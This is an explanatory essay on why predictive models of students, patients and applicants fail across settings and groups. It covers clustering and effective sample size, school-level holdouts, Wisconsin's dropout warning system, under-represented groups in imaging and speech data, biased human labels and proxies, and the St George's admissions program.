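None of these studies varied one cause at a time, so any explanation of the pattern is partly guesswork. How well a model transfers seems to depend partly on what it predicts. American universities all record whether a student enrols again in much the same way, and failing several courses is probably a bad sign at all of them. Boredom, however, has to be judged by an observer and leaves only indirect traces in a log. But Jensen and colleagues moved mood detectors successfully, and Samei and colleagues mention a detector of careless mistakes that worked in both a Philippine high school and an American middle school. Models of school achievement can also fail when moved. Gardner and colleagues report that models trained on American pupils did much worse in less developed countries.

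The features may well matter more than the outcome. Gardner and colleagues spent a year working with the universities to put their records in a common form, with features such as grade average, units failed and high school results, and dropped those that the universities could not reconcile. The remaining features mean roughly the same thing everywhere, but course logs often do not. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (Schwerter, Sabel and colleagues, 2026) reviews the reasons. For example, frequent posting in a course forum may show enthusiasm in one course but only compliance in another where the lecturer awards marks for it. The paper cites Conijn and colleagues (2017), who compared 17 courses at a single institution and found that no set of log features predicted performance consistently and that models transferred poorly from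 one course to another. So the relationship between features and outcome can change even when the institution and the software stay the same.

In Samei and colleagues' own study, the features did carry over. They trained models to recognise two kinds of question in English lessons: open questions, to which the teacher has no set answer, and questions that build on something a pupil has just said. The features described the wording, such as whether the question contained "what" or "why" and where in the sentence it came. Models trained on one type of school, urban or non-urban, and tested on the other were right 60% to 63% of the time, compared with 59% to 62% when trained and tested on the same type. Presumably open questions are worded similarly in any American classroom. But the models were weak even when they weren't moved. Roughly half the questions were open, so guessing would have been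 right about half the time, and a model that has learned only very crude patterns has little accuracy to lose when it is moved.

Simpler models may also transfer better. Schwerter and colleagues trained models in three theoretical computer science courses, with 137, 104 and 148 students, at two German universities in the same metropolitan area. Random Forest, a flexible method that averages many decision trees, was the most accurate within the data it learned from. Elastic Net, a weighted sum whose training procedure penalises large weights, held up better in other courses. With so few students per course, a flexible method can learn peculiarities of the course. Gardner and colleagues likewise got their best results from a penalised weighted sum. Flexibility helps when only the mix of inputs changes and data are plentiful, but here data were scarce and more than the mix of inputs changed.

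Differences in base rates do damage of another kind. In the German courses, both accuracy and calibration declined when a model moved between universities with different shares of failing students. (A model is calibrated if, among students to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% do fail.) Gardner and colleagues measured success by AUC, so their results cannot reveal this problem, and it could be severe. At D, 2% of students leave after a year, and at B 43% do. If the universities differed in nothing but this rate, moving D's model to B would require multiplying every student's odds of leaving by about 37:

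$$\frac{0.43/0.57}{0.02/0.98} \approx 37$$

A student the model gave a 10% chance of leaving would really have about an 80% chance. A rule such as "call anyone with a risk above 30%" would miss most of the students who leave, unless B first corrected the probabilities for its own dropout rate.

Finally, it helps to combine models from several sources. Each university's model reflects some general patterns in why students leave and some peculiarities of that university. Averaging the models keeps the general patterns and partly cancels the peculiarities, as long as these differ between universities. It can't remove an error that all the models share. For example, models from three universities full of recent school-leavers would presumably all be misleading about an evening college for adults. Pooling records from many schools before training can help in a similar way, although it didn't for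 the rural pupils in the 2014 study.

### Why 2,000 pupils can count as 49

A data set with thousands of pupils may contain only a handful of schools, and for some purposes the number of schools matters most. Pupils at the same school tend to get similar marks, because they share teachers and often a neighbourhood. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the intraclass correlation $r$, the share of the variation in marks that lies between schools. If $r$ is 0, a pupil's school doesn't help predict the pupil's mark, and if $r$ is 1, everyone at a school gets the same mark.

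Write the mark of pupil $i$ at school $j$ as an overall mean plus a part shared by the whole school and a part that belongs to the pupil:

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_j + e_{ij}$$

If marks have variance $\sigma^2$, the school part has variance $r\sigma^2$ and the pupil part $(1-r)\sigma^2$. Now suppose an authority picks $k$ schools at random and takes $m$ pupils from each. The average of all their marks contains $k$ independent school parts and $km$ independent pupil parts, so its variance is

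$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{r}{k} + \frac{1-r}{km}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\bigl(1 + (m-1)r\bigr)$$

An average over $n$ independent pupils has variance $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{km}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

With 2,000 pupils from 10 schools and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size is 2,000 divided by 40.8, or about 49. If marks have a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the average is about 2.1 marks. An analyst who treated the pupils as independent would report 0.34 marks.

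Doubling the number of pupils at each school to 400 raises the effective sample size only from 49.0 to 49.5. With ten schools, the effective sample size can't exceed $k/r$, which is 50, however many pupils the authority adds. If the authority instead took 10 pupils from each of 200 schools, the same total of 2,000 pupils would be worth about 714 independent ones. This loss of information occurs even when the authority chooses the schools at random, so it adds to any error from selection.

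The figure of 49 applies to estimating an average, but a prediction model also has to estimate how marks vary with other factors. To learn how much the exam mark rises with last year's test mark, a model can compare pupils within the same school, where the part of the mark they share cancels out. The 2,000 pupils are worth far more than 49 for this purpose, as long as the relationship is the same at every school. For factors that vary only between schools, such as size or whether the school is rural, the pupils are worth fewer than 49. If two of the ten schools are rural, the data contain two examples of a rural school, however many pupils attend them.

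### Holding out whole schools

Clustering also makes the usual held-out test misleading. Take the same ten schools, with 200 pupils from each. The variance of the marks is 225, of which 45 lies between schools and 180 within them. Suppose that none of the recorded features has anything to do with marks, but one is the number of pupils enrolled at the school. Since no two schools are the same size, a flexible model can use enrolment to identify the school. If the school with 812 pupils averages 61, the model will predict 61 for anyone at a school with 812 pupils.

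The authority sets aside a random fifth of the pupils as a test set. The training data includes schoolmates of every test pupil, so the model predicts each test pupil's school average, with a mean squared error of about 181. Predicting the overall average for everyone would have given an error of about 225, so the model appears to explain a fifth of the variation. The authority then uses the model at an eleventh school, which has 820 pupils. It predicts 61 for all of them, because the school nearest in size averaged 61. The expected squared error rises to about 271, which is the original 181 plus 45 because the new school's average differs from the overall average and another 45 because the average of the school nearest in size does too. Predicting the average of the original ten schools would have been better, with an expected squared error of about 230.

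To detect this, the authority can train the model on nine schools, test it on the tenth, and repeat this until each school has been left out once. The average error would be close to 271. The authority should also look at the ten separate errors, because ten schools are a small sample and the average can hide one school where the model fails badly. Developers have to split the data by school when tuning the model too, because a random split will tend to favour the settings that best help the model recognise schools.

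Which records to hold out depends on where the authority will use the model. If it will predict for next year's pupils at the same ten schools, information about each school's usual level is legitimate and useful, and the authority should hold out the most recent year. Gardner and colleagues similarly trained on earlier students and tested on those who entered in autumn 2019. If the model is for new schools, the authority should hold out whole schools. If it is for a new kind of school, the authority should hold out every school of one kind, as Ocumpaugh and colleagues in effect did. If all ten schools are in towns, holding out one at a time wouldn't show how well the model predicts for rural schools.

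Testing a model on data that too closely resembles its training data can overstate its accuracy. Samei and colleagues had questions from 120 classrooms in 21 schools. They repeatedly trained models on part of the data and tested them on the rest, until every question had been tested. These models were right 64% of the time for open questions and 62% for the other type. When the researchers instead trained models on all the data and tested them on its urban and non-urban parts, accuracy was between 68% and 70%. But these models had already seen the test questions, so the improvement would disappear with new teachers.

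### Two schools in Portugal

Many published models of student performance use data that make a proper test across schools nearly impossible. A popular example is the Portuguese student performance data, which Paulo Cortez and Alice Silva introduced in *Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance* (2008). It has one file of 395 records for mathematics and another of 649 for Portuguese, with some pupils in both. Each record has 33 columns, including family background, study time, absences and marks for three periods. The third-period mark is usually the label.

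All the pupils come from two secondary schools, Gabriel Pereira and Mousinho da Silveira. In the mathematics file, 349 of the 395 records (88%) are from Gabriel Pereira and 46 are from Mousinho da Silveira. The Portuguese file is more even, with 423 records from Gabriel Pereira and 226 from Mousinho da Silveira. A random test set from the mathematics file will therefore mostly show how well a model does at Gabriel Pereira.

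Training on one school and testing on the other is more informative, but it gives only one comparison in each direction. If the two schools had been picked at random from all those in Portugal, and the intraclass correlation were 0.2, the 395 mathematics records would carry as much information about the national average as six independent pupils. The formula above doesn't apply directly because the schools contribute unequal numbers of pupils, but the reasoning is the same. A model that does well on this file may be a good model of only one school in the 2000s.

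Zhao, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Improvement of Applicability in Student Performance Prediction Based on Transfer Learning*, used these data to study how to adapt a model to a different group of pupils. The files record each pupil's school, but the researchers instead used a clustering algorithm to group pupils with similar features. They trained a neural network on one group and tested it on the other. In mathematics, the network's typical error rose from 4.8 to 6.2 marks on a scale of 0 to 20. Retraining part of the network on pupils from the second group reduced the error to 4.6.

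Despite this improvement, the adapted network did not clearly outperform predicting the group's average mark for everyone. The paper reports R², the share of the variation in marks that a model explains, which is negative when the model does worse than that constant guess. R² was −0.03 in the original group and −3.11 in the new one, and retraining raised it only to −1.24, so the adapted network's squared error was still more than twice that of the constant guess. In Portuguese, the two were roughly equal. The study shows that retraining can improve a model that performs badly after being moved, but it provides almost no evidence about moving models between schools.

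### What the school already predicts in Wisconsin

Wisconsin, by contrast, had data on nearly every school in the state and meant its model for those same schools. From 2012 its Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated almost a decade of its predictions in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. The state fitted new models every year, using the five most recent cohorts whose outcomes it knew. For pupils in eighth grade in 2020–21, for instance, it used data on those who had been in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. The gap was unavoidable because it takes four years or more to find out who graduates.

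The predictions sorted pupils fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80 over about 215,000 pupils. Earlier work on the system had led the state to expect 0.86. About 97% of pupils labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and under 70% at high risk.

The scores underestimated pupils' chances of graduating, more so for White pupils, even though they are the majority in Wisconsin. Among pupils whose real graduation rate was 80%, White pupils scored around 0.35 and non-White pupils around 0.6. A school that helped the lowest scorers first would have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were equally likely to drop out. This suggests that a group can be well represented in the training data and still get less accurate scores than other groups.

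Perdomo and colleagues then tested how much the predictions depended on information about individual pupils. They separated features of the school and district, such as size, budget and average income, from individual features, such as test scores, absences and disciplinary record. Once a model had the school and district features, adding the individual ones improved it only slightly. Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income and race, and within a school, pupils' individual features were only weakly related to graduation. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts.

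They therefore argue that the state could direct help to schools instead of ranking pupils, and lose nothing. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would also be a more actionable way to raise graduation rates. The argument depends on help working equally well for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate. If tutoring did far more for the pupils at greatest risk than for their schoolmates, finding those pupils would be more useful than they suggest. However, the evidence that individual labels helped anyone is weak. Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just either side of the cutoff and estimated that a high-risk label instead of a moderate one raised the chance of graduating by about 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 12.

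The finding also affects how far such a model can be trusted elsewhere. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the school a pupil attended the year before among the inputs. That is sensible for predicting next year's dropouts at the same schools, but what the model has learned about particular Wisconsin schools is of no use in another state. A developer there therefore can't infer from an AUC of 0.80 in Wisconsin how well the model would perform. Perdomo and colleagues think school-level targeting might work as well in similar states such as Minnesota or Illinois, but warn against assuming so for somewhere as different as New York City.

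The system is no longer available in Wisconsin either. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told school districts in a letter that it was pausing its early warning systems from 12 October 2023 while it looked into data tools that would better meet schools' current needs. Its website advises districts to rely on local data in the meantime.

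## Faces, scans and speech: when a group is scarce in the data

The Wisconsin scores showed that a group can make up a large share of the data and still get inaccurate predictions. To measure how much the share matters, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same. This is fairly easy with large collections of labelled images, because a researcher can leave some of them out. The best-known finding about scarce groups, however, came from tests of finished products.

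In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Error rates were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Two standard collections of face photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (about 80% in one and 86% in the other), so the scarcity of darker-skinned faces was an obvious possible explanation. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies responded by collecting more data on the groups their programs had failed, and that overall accuracy often rose as well. That supports the scarcity explanation, although the companies may have changed other parts of their programs at the same time.

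Face recognition is a different task, in which an algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 NIST published tests of 189 such algorithms. False matches, where an algorithm takes two people for one, were often 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others. Rates were generally high for East Asian faces, but several algorithms developed in China had low rates for them. Chinese developers presumably trained on more East Asian faces, though NIST did not test the cause. (The ratios describe the algorithms of 2019, and accuracy has improved a good deal since.)

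### Changing the sex ratio of chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to detect 14 chest diseases, with women making up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images. The images came from a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease, so that a difference in how common the diseases were could not explain the results. They repeated the experiment 20 times with different random splits and calculated the AUC separately for men and women.

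Networks trained on one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when a quarter of the training images came from one sex, the average AUC for that sex was significantly lower than with an equal split. But a network trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well on each sex as a network trained only on that sex. The same pattern appeared with two other network designs and in a second collection of 224,316 X-rays. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the pattern to anatomical differences that change the images.

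### Own examples and everyone's examples

Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for such patterns. If the training data contain $n$ examples, of which $n_g$ come from group $g$, the model's error on that group is roughly

$$\text{error}_g \approx \sigma_g^2\, n_g^{-p} + \tau_g^2\, n^{-q} + \delta_g$$

The first term shrinks only as the number of examples from the group grows, and the second shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The third, $\delta_g$, does not shrink however much data the developer collects. The powers $p$ and $q$ determine how fast the first two terms shrink, and $\sigma_g^2$ and $\tau_g^2$ are constants fitted to the data (here $\sigma_g$ is not a standard deviation). The formula holds only once a group has some minimum number of examples.

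Both counts matter in the school example. A model with school type as a feature can learn the offset for public schools only from pupils at public schools, but it can learn the effect of absences from all pupils if absences lower marks equally in both kinds of school.

Suppose a group makes up 10% of the target population and the developer can afford 10,000 training examples. Take $\sigma_g^2 = 2$ for both groups and $p = 0.5$, close to the values of $p$ that Rolf and colleagues estimated for one set of photographs. The first term then gives these errors, in percentage points:

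| Small group's share of the training data | Error, small group | Error, large group | Average error in the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.0 | 2.0 | 3.81 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 2.1 | 2.53 |
| 19% | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.46 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.83 |

The average error is lowest when the small group has nearly twice its share of the population. At the lowest point, swapping an example from one group for an example from the other makes no difference to the average. If group $g$ makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the population and $\alpha_g$ of the training data, the benefit of one more example from it is proportional to $\gamma_g \sigma_g^2 \alpha_g^{-(p+1)}$. Setting this equal across groups gives the best shares:

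$$\alpha_g^* = \frac{(\gamma_g \sigma_g^2)^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h (\gamma_h \sigma_h^2)^{1/(p+1)}}$$

So even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should usually over-represent a small group, as long as the groups are about equally hard to learn. The average is also a poor guide to the error within each group. It barely changes between the 10% and 19% rows, even though the small group's error falls by more than a quarter.

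Rolf and colleagues found the same flatness in real data. They varied the mix of two groups in each of five data sets while keeping the total number of examples fixed. In one, the model sorted photographs of animals and vehicles by whether the subject moves by air or by land. Its average error rose sharply when animals made up less than 10% or more than 80% of the training images, and its accuracy on each group depended almost entirely on examples from that group. For book reviews, online courses and census incomes, the total number of examples mattered more. With skin images, photographs of patients aged 55 and over helped the model with younger patients, but photographs of younger patients hardly helped it with older ones.

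They also tried importance weighting. It helped most with the image data when a group was very scarce, but less than a better mix of training data would have. It made little difference for the courses and incomes, and worsened the predictions of book ratings.

The formula is less reliable for planning than for describing. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half of history books and half of fantasy, and used it to choose the mix for a larger set. On average, the chosen mix gave a smaller error for the genre with the higher error than either an equal split or the population's own mix. But when they repeated this with ten different pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a set of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

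### Groups that don't need their own examples

Adding examples from a group does not always make a model more accurate for that group. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models already trained on a random part of a data set and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on new examples. They varied one group's share of the new examples from 0% to 100% in eleven steps. A model that detects fluid around the lungs did equally well on older patients whether or not the new X-rays included any. But a model that detects skin lesions was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the new examples included none from that source.

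According to three common explanations, a group benefits from more examples if it was rare in the original data, if the original model did badly on it, or if one label is much more common than the other within it. In tests, none of these consistently predicted which groups benefited. For instance, patients with medical support devices made up less than 20% of the original X-rays, yet adding more images of them brought no improvement.

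Alloula and colleagues argue that the effect of a group's scarcity depends on how far apart the model places the two groups internally. A neural network turns each image into a long list of numbers before classifying it. If sick older patients and sick younger patients get nearly the same numbers, and so do healthy ones, whatever the model learns from one group applies to the other. They prove a version of this for the case where only the network's last layer changes during training, and in their experiments greater separation goes with greater sensitivity to scarcity.

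This result is more compatible with the X-ray study than it seems, because the models in the 2025 experiments had already been trained on data from both groups before fine-tuning. Larrazabal and colleagues started from a network trained on everyday photographs, so the model they trained on men's X-rays had never been given a woman's. A model may need some examples of a group early in training but few afterwards. Still, Alloula and colleagues cite two other studies in which accuracy on women's medical images stayed constant, or even fell, as the proportion of women in the training data rose. The effect of the sex ratio evidently varies between medical tasks.

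### Bias, variance and noise

To know whether more data will help a group, a developer has to know what kind of error the group suffers from. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split the expected error on each group into three parts:

$$\text{error}_g = \text{noise}_g + \text{bias}_g + \text{variance}_g$$

Noise here means variation in the outcome that the recorded features can't predict, including random mistakes by examiners. Bias is the error that remains, relative to the best possible prediction, when the model's predictions are averaged over many possible training samples. Variance is the error that arises because predictions change from one training sample to another. The gap in error between two groups is the sum of their differences in noise, bias and variance, some of which may cancel.

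The error from using a single offset for private and public schools was pure bias, so more records of the same kind could not reduce it.

To see the effect on variance, suppose a model does have school type as a feature and estimates a separate offset for town and rural schools. Each pupil's final mark also varies unpredictably, with a standard deviation of 10 marks, so the noise variance is 100 in both groups. The variance of the estimated offset is $100/2{,}500 = 0.04$ with 2,500 town pupils and $100/25 = 4$ with 25 rural pupils. Adding the noise variance gives expected squared errors of 100.04 for town pupils and 104 for rural pupils. Records for another 75 rural pupils would cut the rural error to 101.

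Now suppose that rural marks also depend on how long the journey to school takes, which nobody has recorded, and that this raises the noise for rural pupils to 150. A million more rural records would still leave a gap of 50, but recording the journey time might close it.

More data of the same kind therefore reduces variance, while bias calls for a more flexible model and noise for better features. (Yes-or-no predictions have a complication. Where the model's usual answer is wrong, variance helps, because some training samples happen to produce the right answer. More data can then make the model more consistently wrong.)

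Chen and colleagues suggest training the model on larger and larger portions of the data and plotting each group's error. If a group's curve is still falling steeply, more examples should help. If it has levelled off, the developer should look for a better model or new features, starting with the kinds of people for whom the gap between groups is largest. However, this test makes it hard to separate bias from noise, since both remain when the curve flattens.

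Splitting error into bias, variance and noise also gives a reason not to force equal error rates. If two groups differ in noise, a model without new information can have equal expected errors on both only if it has more bias or variance than the best possible model. In practice, this can mean making predictions worse for the better-served group. Some methods do this by randomising predictions, which Chen and colleagues consider ethically unjustifiable in clinical tasks such as scoring how ill a patient is.

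### Accented speech

Outsiders can measure gaps in accuracy between groups in commercial speech recognition systems, but they usually can't retrain the systems to find the cause. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues tested 16 prominent systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of recordings covering a range of English accents. They dispute the common assumption that larger, more universal models will steadily close the gaps.

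Scarcity could produce persistent gaps. In Rolf and colleagues' formula, adding a huge amount of mainstream speech shrinks the second term for everyone but leaves the first term unchanged for speakers of a rare accent. A large $\delta_g$ would produce a similar-looking gap, though, and might arise because one group's recordings were of poorer quality or because transcribers made more mistakes on them.

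An outsider could look for other causes by testing one system on the same accents in quiet and in noise. If the accuracy gaps between accents widened in noise, the share of each accent in the training data couldn't be the whole explanation, because it would be the same in both conditions. It could still contribute if a model trained on less speech in an accent loses more accuracy on that accent when the sound is poor. Testing that would require training the same system on different amounts of accented speech. Meanwhile, Howard University and Google Research have partnered to increase the representation of Black American dialects.

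### What balancing can and cannot do

"Balancing the data" can mean three things. In the table, 1,000 of the 10,000 examples come from the small group, and the error is 6.3 points for that group and 2.1 for the other. Discarding 8,000 examples from the large group leaves 1,000 in each, which equalizes the errors at 6.3 but helps neither group. Repeating each of the small group's examples nine times keeps all the data and gives that group more weight in training, but adds no new information. Only collecting 8,000 new examples from the small group lowers its error to 2.1.

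Rolf and colleagues note that targeting a group for data collection can subject its members to undue surveillance or sidestep their consent. Training on equal numbers from each group also produces equal errors only if the groups are equally hard to predict. Several of the studies that Alloula and colleagues review found that an equal split was not the fairest one, while others found that simple rebalancing helped a great deal.

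A correction that makes a model fairer in one place may not work in another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied models for X-rays, skin images and eye images, including six chest X-ray collections from around the world. These models can infer a patient's demographic group from the image and may use it as a shortcut to a diagnosis. Methods that discourage these shortcuts made the models fairer on patients from the original source, but often not on patients from elsewhere. The models that stayed fairest in new places tended to be those that encoded the least demographic information. A hospital that buys a model therefore can't rely on a fairness test from the developer's own hospital.

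### Auditing data before training

A developer who counts patients by sex, age and race may also miss the attributes that could mislead a model. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) built a tool called G-AUDIT to check medical data sets before anyone trains a model on them. It looks for such attributes by checking which ones are both related to the label and easy to detect in the data.

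The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, published in August 2026, describes the kind of fault the tool is meant to catch. One model learned to associate clinicians' pen marks with malignant skin lesions, and gave 40% more false alarms on images with such marks. In another case, a data set combined images from a cancer clinic and a general skin clinic. The cancer clinic used a different imaging system and often put a ruler in the picture to track a tumour's growth. A model can score well on such data by recognising the ruler or the camera, and then fail on a photograph a patient takes with a phone.

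When the researchers ran G-AUDIT on a set of medical images, the attributes with the highest risk were image height, image width and the year of collection. In health records used to study stigmatising language by doctors, clinical specialty had the highest risk, and for several tasks it carried more risk than the patient's sex or race. This fits Alloula and colleagues' finding that the source of a skin image can matter a great deal. But such an audit can only examine recorded attributes, and in 2020 Larrazabal and colleagues complained that most public medical image sets didn't even give each patient's sex. They also found no explicit mention of sex in the FDA's guidance on describing the patients used to test computer-aided diagnosis systems.

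### "Sufficiently representative" in EU law

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the people on whom the system will be used and take account of the place and setting.

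The article sets no minimum share for any group, and a single figure would be hard to justify. In the chest X-ray experiments, a 25% share was too small for either sex, but developers could fine-tune a model without images of older patients if it had already been trained on some. A developer could make a better case by reporting each group's error rate, along with curves showing whether more examples would still reduce it.

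An amendment to the law, in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as school admissions and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

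## When the label is itself a human judgement

The AI Act requires data to be as free of errors as possible. This is hardest to achieve when the labels are opinions, because nobody can look up the correct mark for an essay or decision on a job application. Even a data set that contains every group in the right proportions can train a model to mark one group down if the people who labelled the data did the same.

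### Truth, bias and noise

The recorded label for case $i$ can be written as the sum of three parts:

$$y_i = t_i + b_{g(i)} + e_i$$

Here $t_i$ is the true value, $b_{g(i)}$ is the systematic bias for or against the case's group, and $e_i$ is noise with mean zero. Suppose examiners mark one group's essays 4 points too low, and all marks also vary at random with a standard deviation of 8. The bias is hard to detect in a single essay because the noise is typically larger. Averaging over 400 essays from the group reduces the noise to $8/\sqrt{400} = 0.4$ points, and averaging over 40,000 reduces it to 0.04, but the bias is still 4 points in both averages.

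A model trained to minimise squared error learns the average label for each combination of features, so the same thing happens inside it. If the features include the group,

$$E[y \mid x, g] = E[t \mid x, g] + b_g$$

The noise has dropped out, and the model gives these pupils 4 points less than their essays deserve.

Noise averages out this well only if the errors on different essays are independent. Suppose eight examiners mark 50 essays each, and half of the noise variance of 64 comes from differences in how strict the examiners are. The variance of the average is then $32/8 + 32/400 = 4.08$, which leaves about 2 points of noise, compared with 0.4 if the errors were independent. The same kind of clustering made 2,000 pupils count as 49.

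Such a model can be more accurate than the examiners and still inherit all of their bias. If the features are good enough to predict the true mark exactly, the model's error is 4 points for the marked-down group and zero for everyone else. The examiners' typical error is $\sqrt{4^2 + 8^2} \approx 8.9$ points for that group and 8 for the others. The model is more accurate for both groups, but the gap between their errors grows from 0.9 points to 4.

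Rambachan and Roth prove a general version of this inheritance. In their example, a model learns to predict whether police officers will search a person. The more biased the officers are against a group, the more searches the model predicts for it. (Labels that record what a search found can behave quite differently.)

### Formulas that outperform the people they copy

Psychologists knew long before modern machine learning that a formula fitted to a person's judgements could outperform the person. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), 29 clinical psychologists rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patients' scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of 11 questionnaire scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's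 ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical formula. The formulas also tended to outperform the psychologists when Goldberg fitted them on a small set of patients and tested them on new ones.

Goldberg used an equation from earlier work to separate the reasons:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = G R_e R_s + C\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}, \qquad r_{\text{formula}} = G R_e$$

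$R_e$ measures how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and $R_s$ measures how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. $G$ is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, and $C$ is the correlation between their prediction errors.

For the typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ 0.46, $R_s$ 0.77 and $C$ 0.08. The formula therefore scores $0.68 \times 0.46 = 0.31$. The psychologist loses 0.07 of this by departing from the weighted sum and regains nearly 0.05 because some departures reflect real patterns that a weighted sum can't express.

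If the formula works by removing noise, it should improve little on judgements that contain little noise. Goldberg's data support this. The average of all 29 psychologists' ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, and a formula fitted to that average correlated at 0.33. The formula gained nothing because averaging had already removed most of the noise, and it lost some valid exceptions.

The formula cannot remove a consistent mistake. If a psychologist gives too much weight to the wrong score, so does the formula, which is why $G$ appears unchanged in both halves of the equation. A habit of marking down one group would carry over in the same way. When the true outcome is on record, it makes a better label than anyone's opinion. For example, the best weighted sum fitted to the diagnoses themselves reached 0.46.

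Dawes (1979) reviewed further tests in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Formulas had beaten 26 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists, as well as every judge in a study that predicted graduate students' first-year grades at the University of Illinois. Dawes had found the same in 1971 with applicants to the graduate psychology programme at the University of Oregon. The only published exception Dawes knew of involved 43 bank loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time, and the formulas fitted to their judgements were right 72% of the time. But when Goldberg rescaled the firms' financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they were modelled on.

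It is less clear how much these formulas owe to the judges. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports that even sums with random weights could outperform real judges, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. At Oregon, an equally weighted sum of test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college had a correlation of 0.48 with the faculty's later ratings of students. The admissions committee's own ratings had a correlation of 0.19, although that figure is based on only 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. People seem to be good at choosing which factors to consider but poor at combining them. A model trained on their decisions can correct that weakness, but if they use a factor they should ignore, such as an applicant's surname, the model will tend to use it too.

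### Deleting the group variable

The obvious remedy is to remove the group from the features. If one group's labels carry a bias of $b$ and everyone else's are unbiased, the model then learns

$$E[y \mid x] = E[t \mid x] + b\,P(g \mid x)$$

where $P(g \mid x)$ is the chance that a pupil with features $x$ belongs to the group. The bias is still there, spread over pupils according to how much their other features suggest membership.

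Suppose the group makes up 1,000 of a county's 5,000 pupils. The northern district has 800 pupils from the group and 200 others, while the southern district has 200 from the group and 3,800 others. True marks average the same in both districts. If district is the only proxy, the model takes $0.8 \times 4 = 3.2$ points off every pupil in the north and $0.05 \times 4 = 0.2$ off every pupil in the south.

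| What the features reveal | Average deduction, group | Average deduction, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group membership | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| District only | 2.6 | 0.35 | 2.25 |
| Nothing about the group | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Deleting the column removed less than half of the gap and shifted some of the deduction onto other pupils in the north. If the records also contain surnames or languages spoken at home, $P(g \mid x)$ will be close to 0 or 1 for most pupils, and the gap will return to nearly 4. Deletion removes the whole gap only when the remaining features contain no information about the group, which is rare in detailed records about people.

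### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, a London medical school, ran into both problems, biased judgements and proxies, when it automated its initial screening of applications. This stage eliminated three-quarters of applicants. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, who screened applications himself, studied how the selectors made their choices and wrote a program to copy them, hoping to save work and make selection more consistent. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selectors' gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

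The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and women lost 3 points on average. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex.

Some staff members noticed during an internal review that name and birthplace affected the score. Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced the Race Relations Act. The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, a government minister told Parliament that the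 school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, *St. George's medical school*, 1988). The school offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

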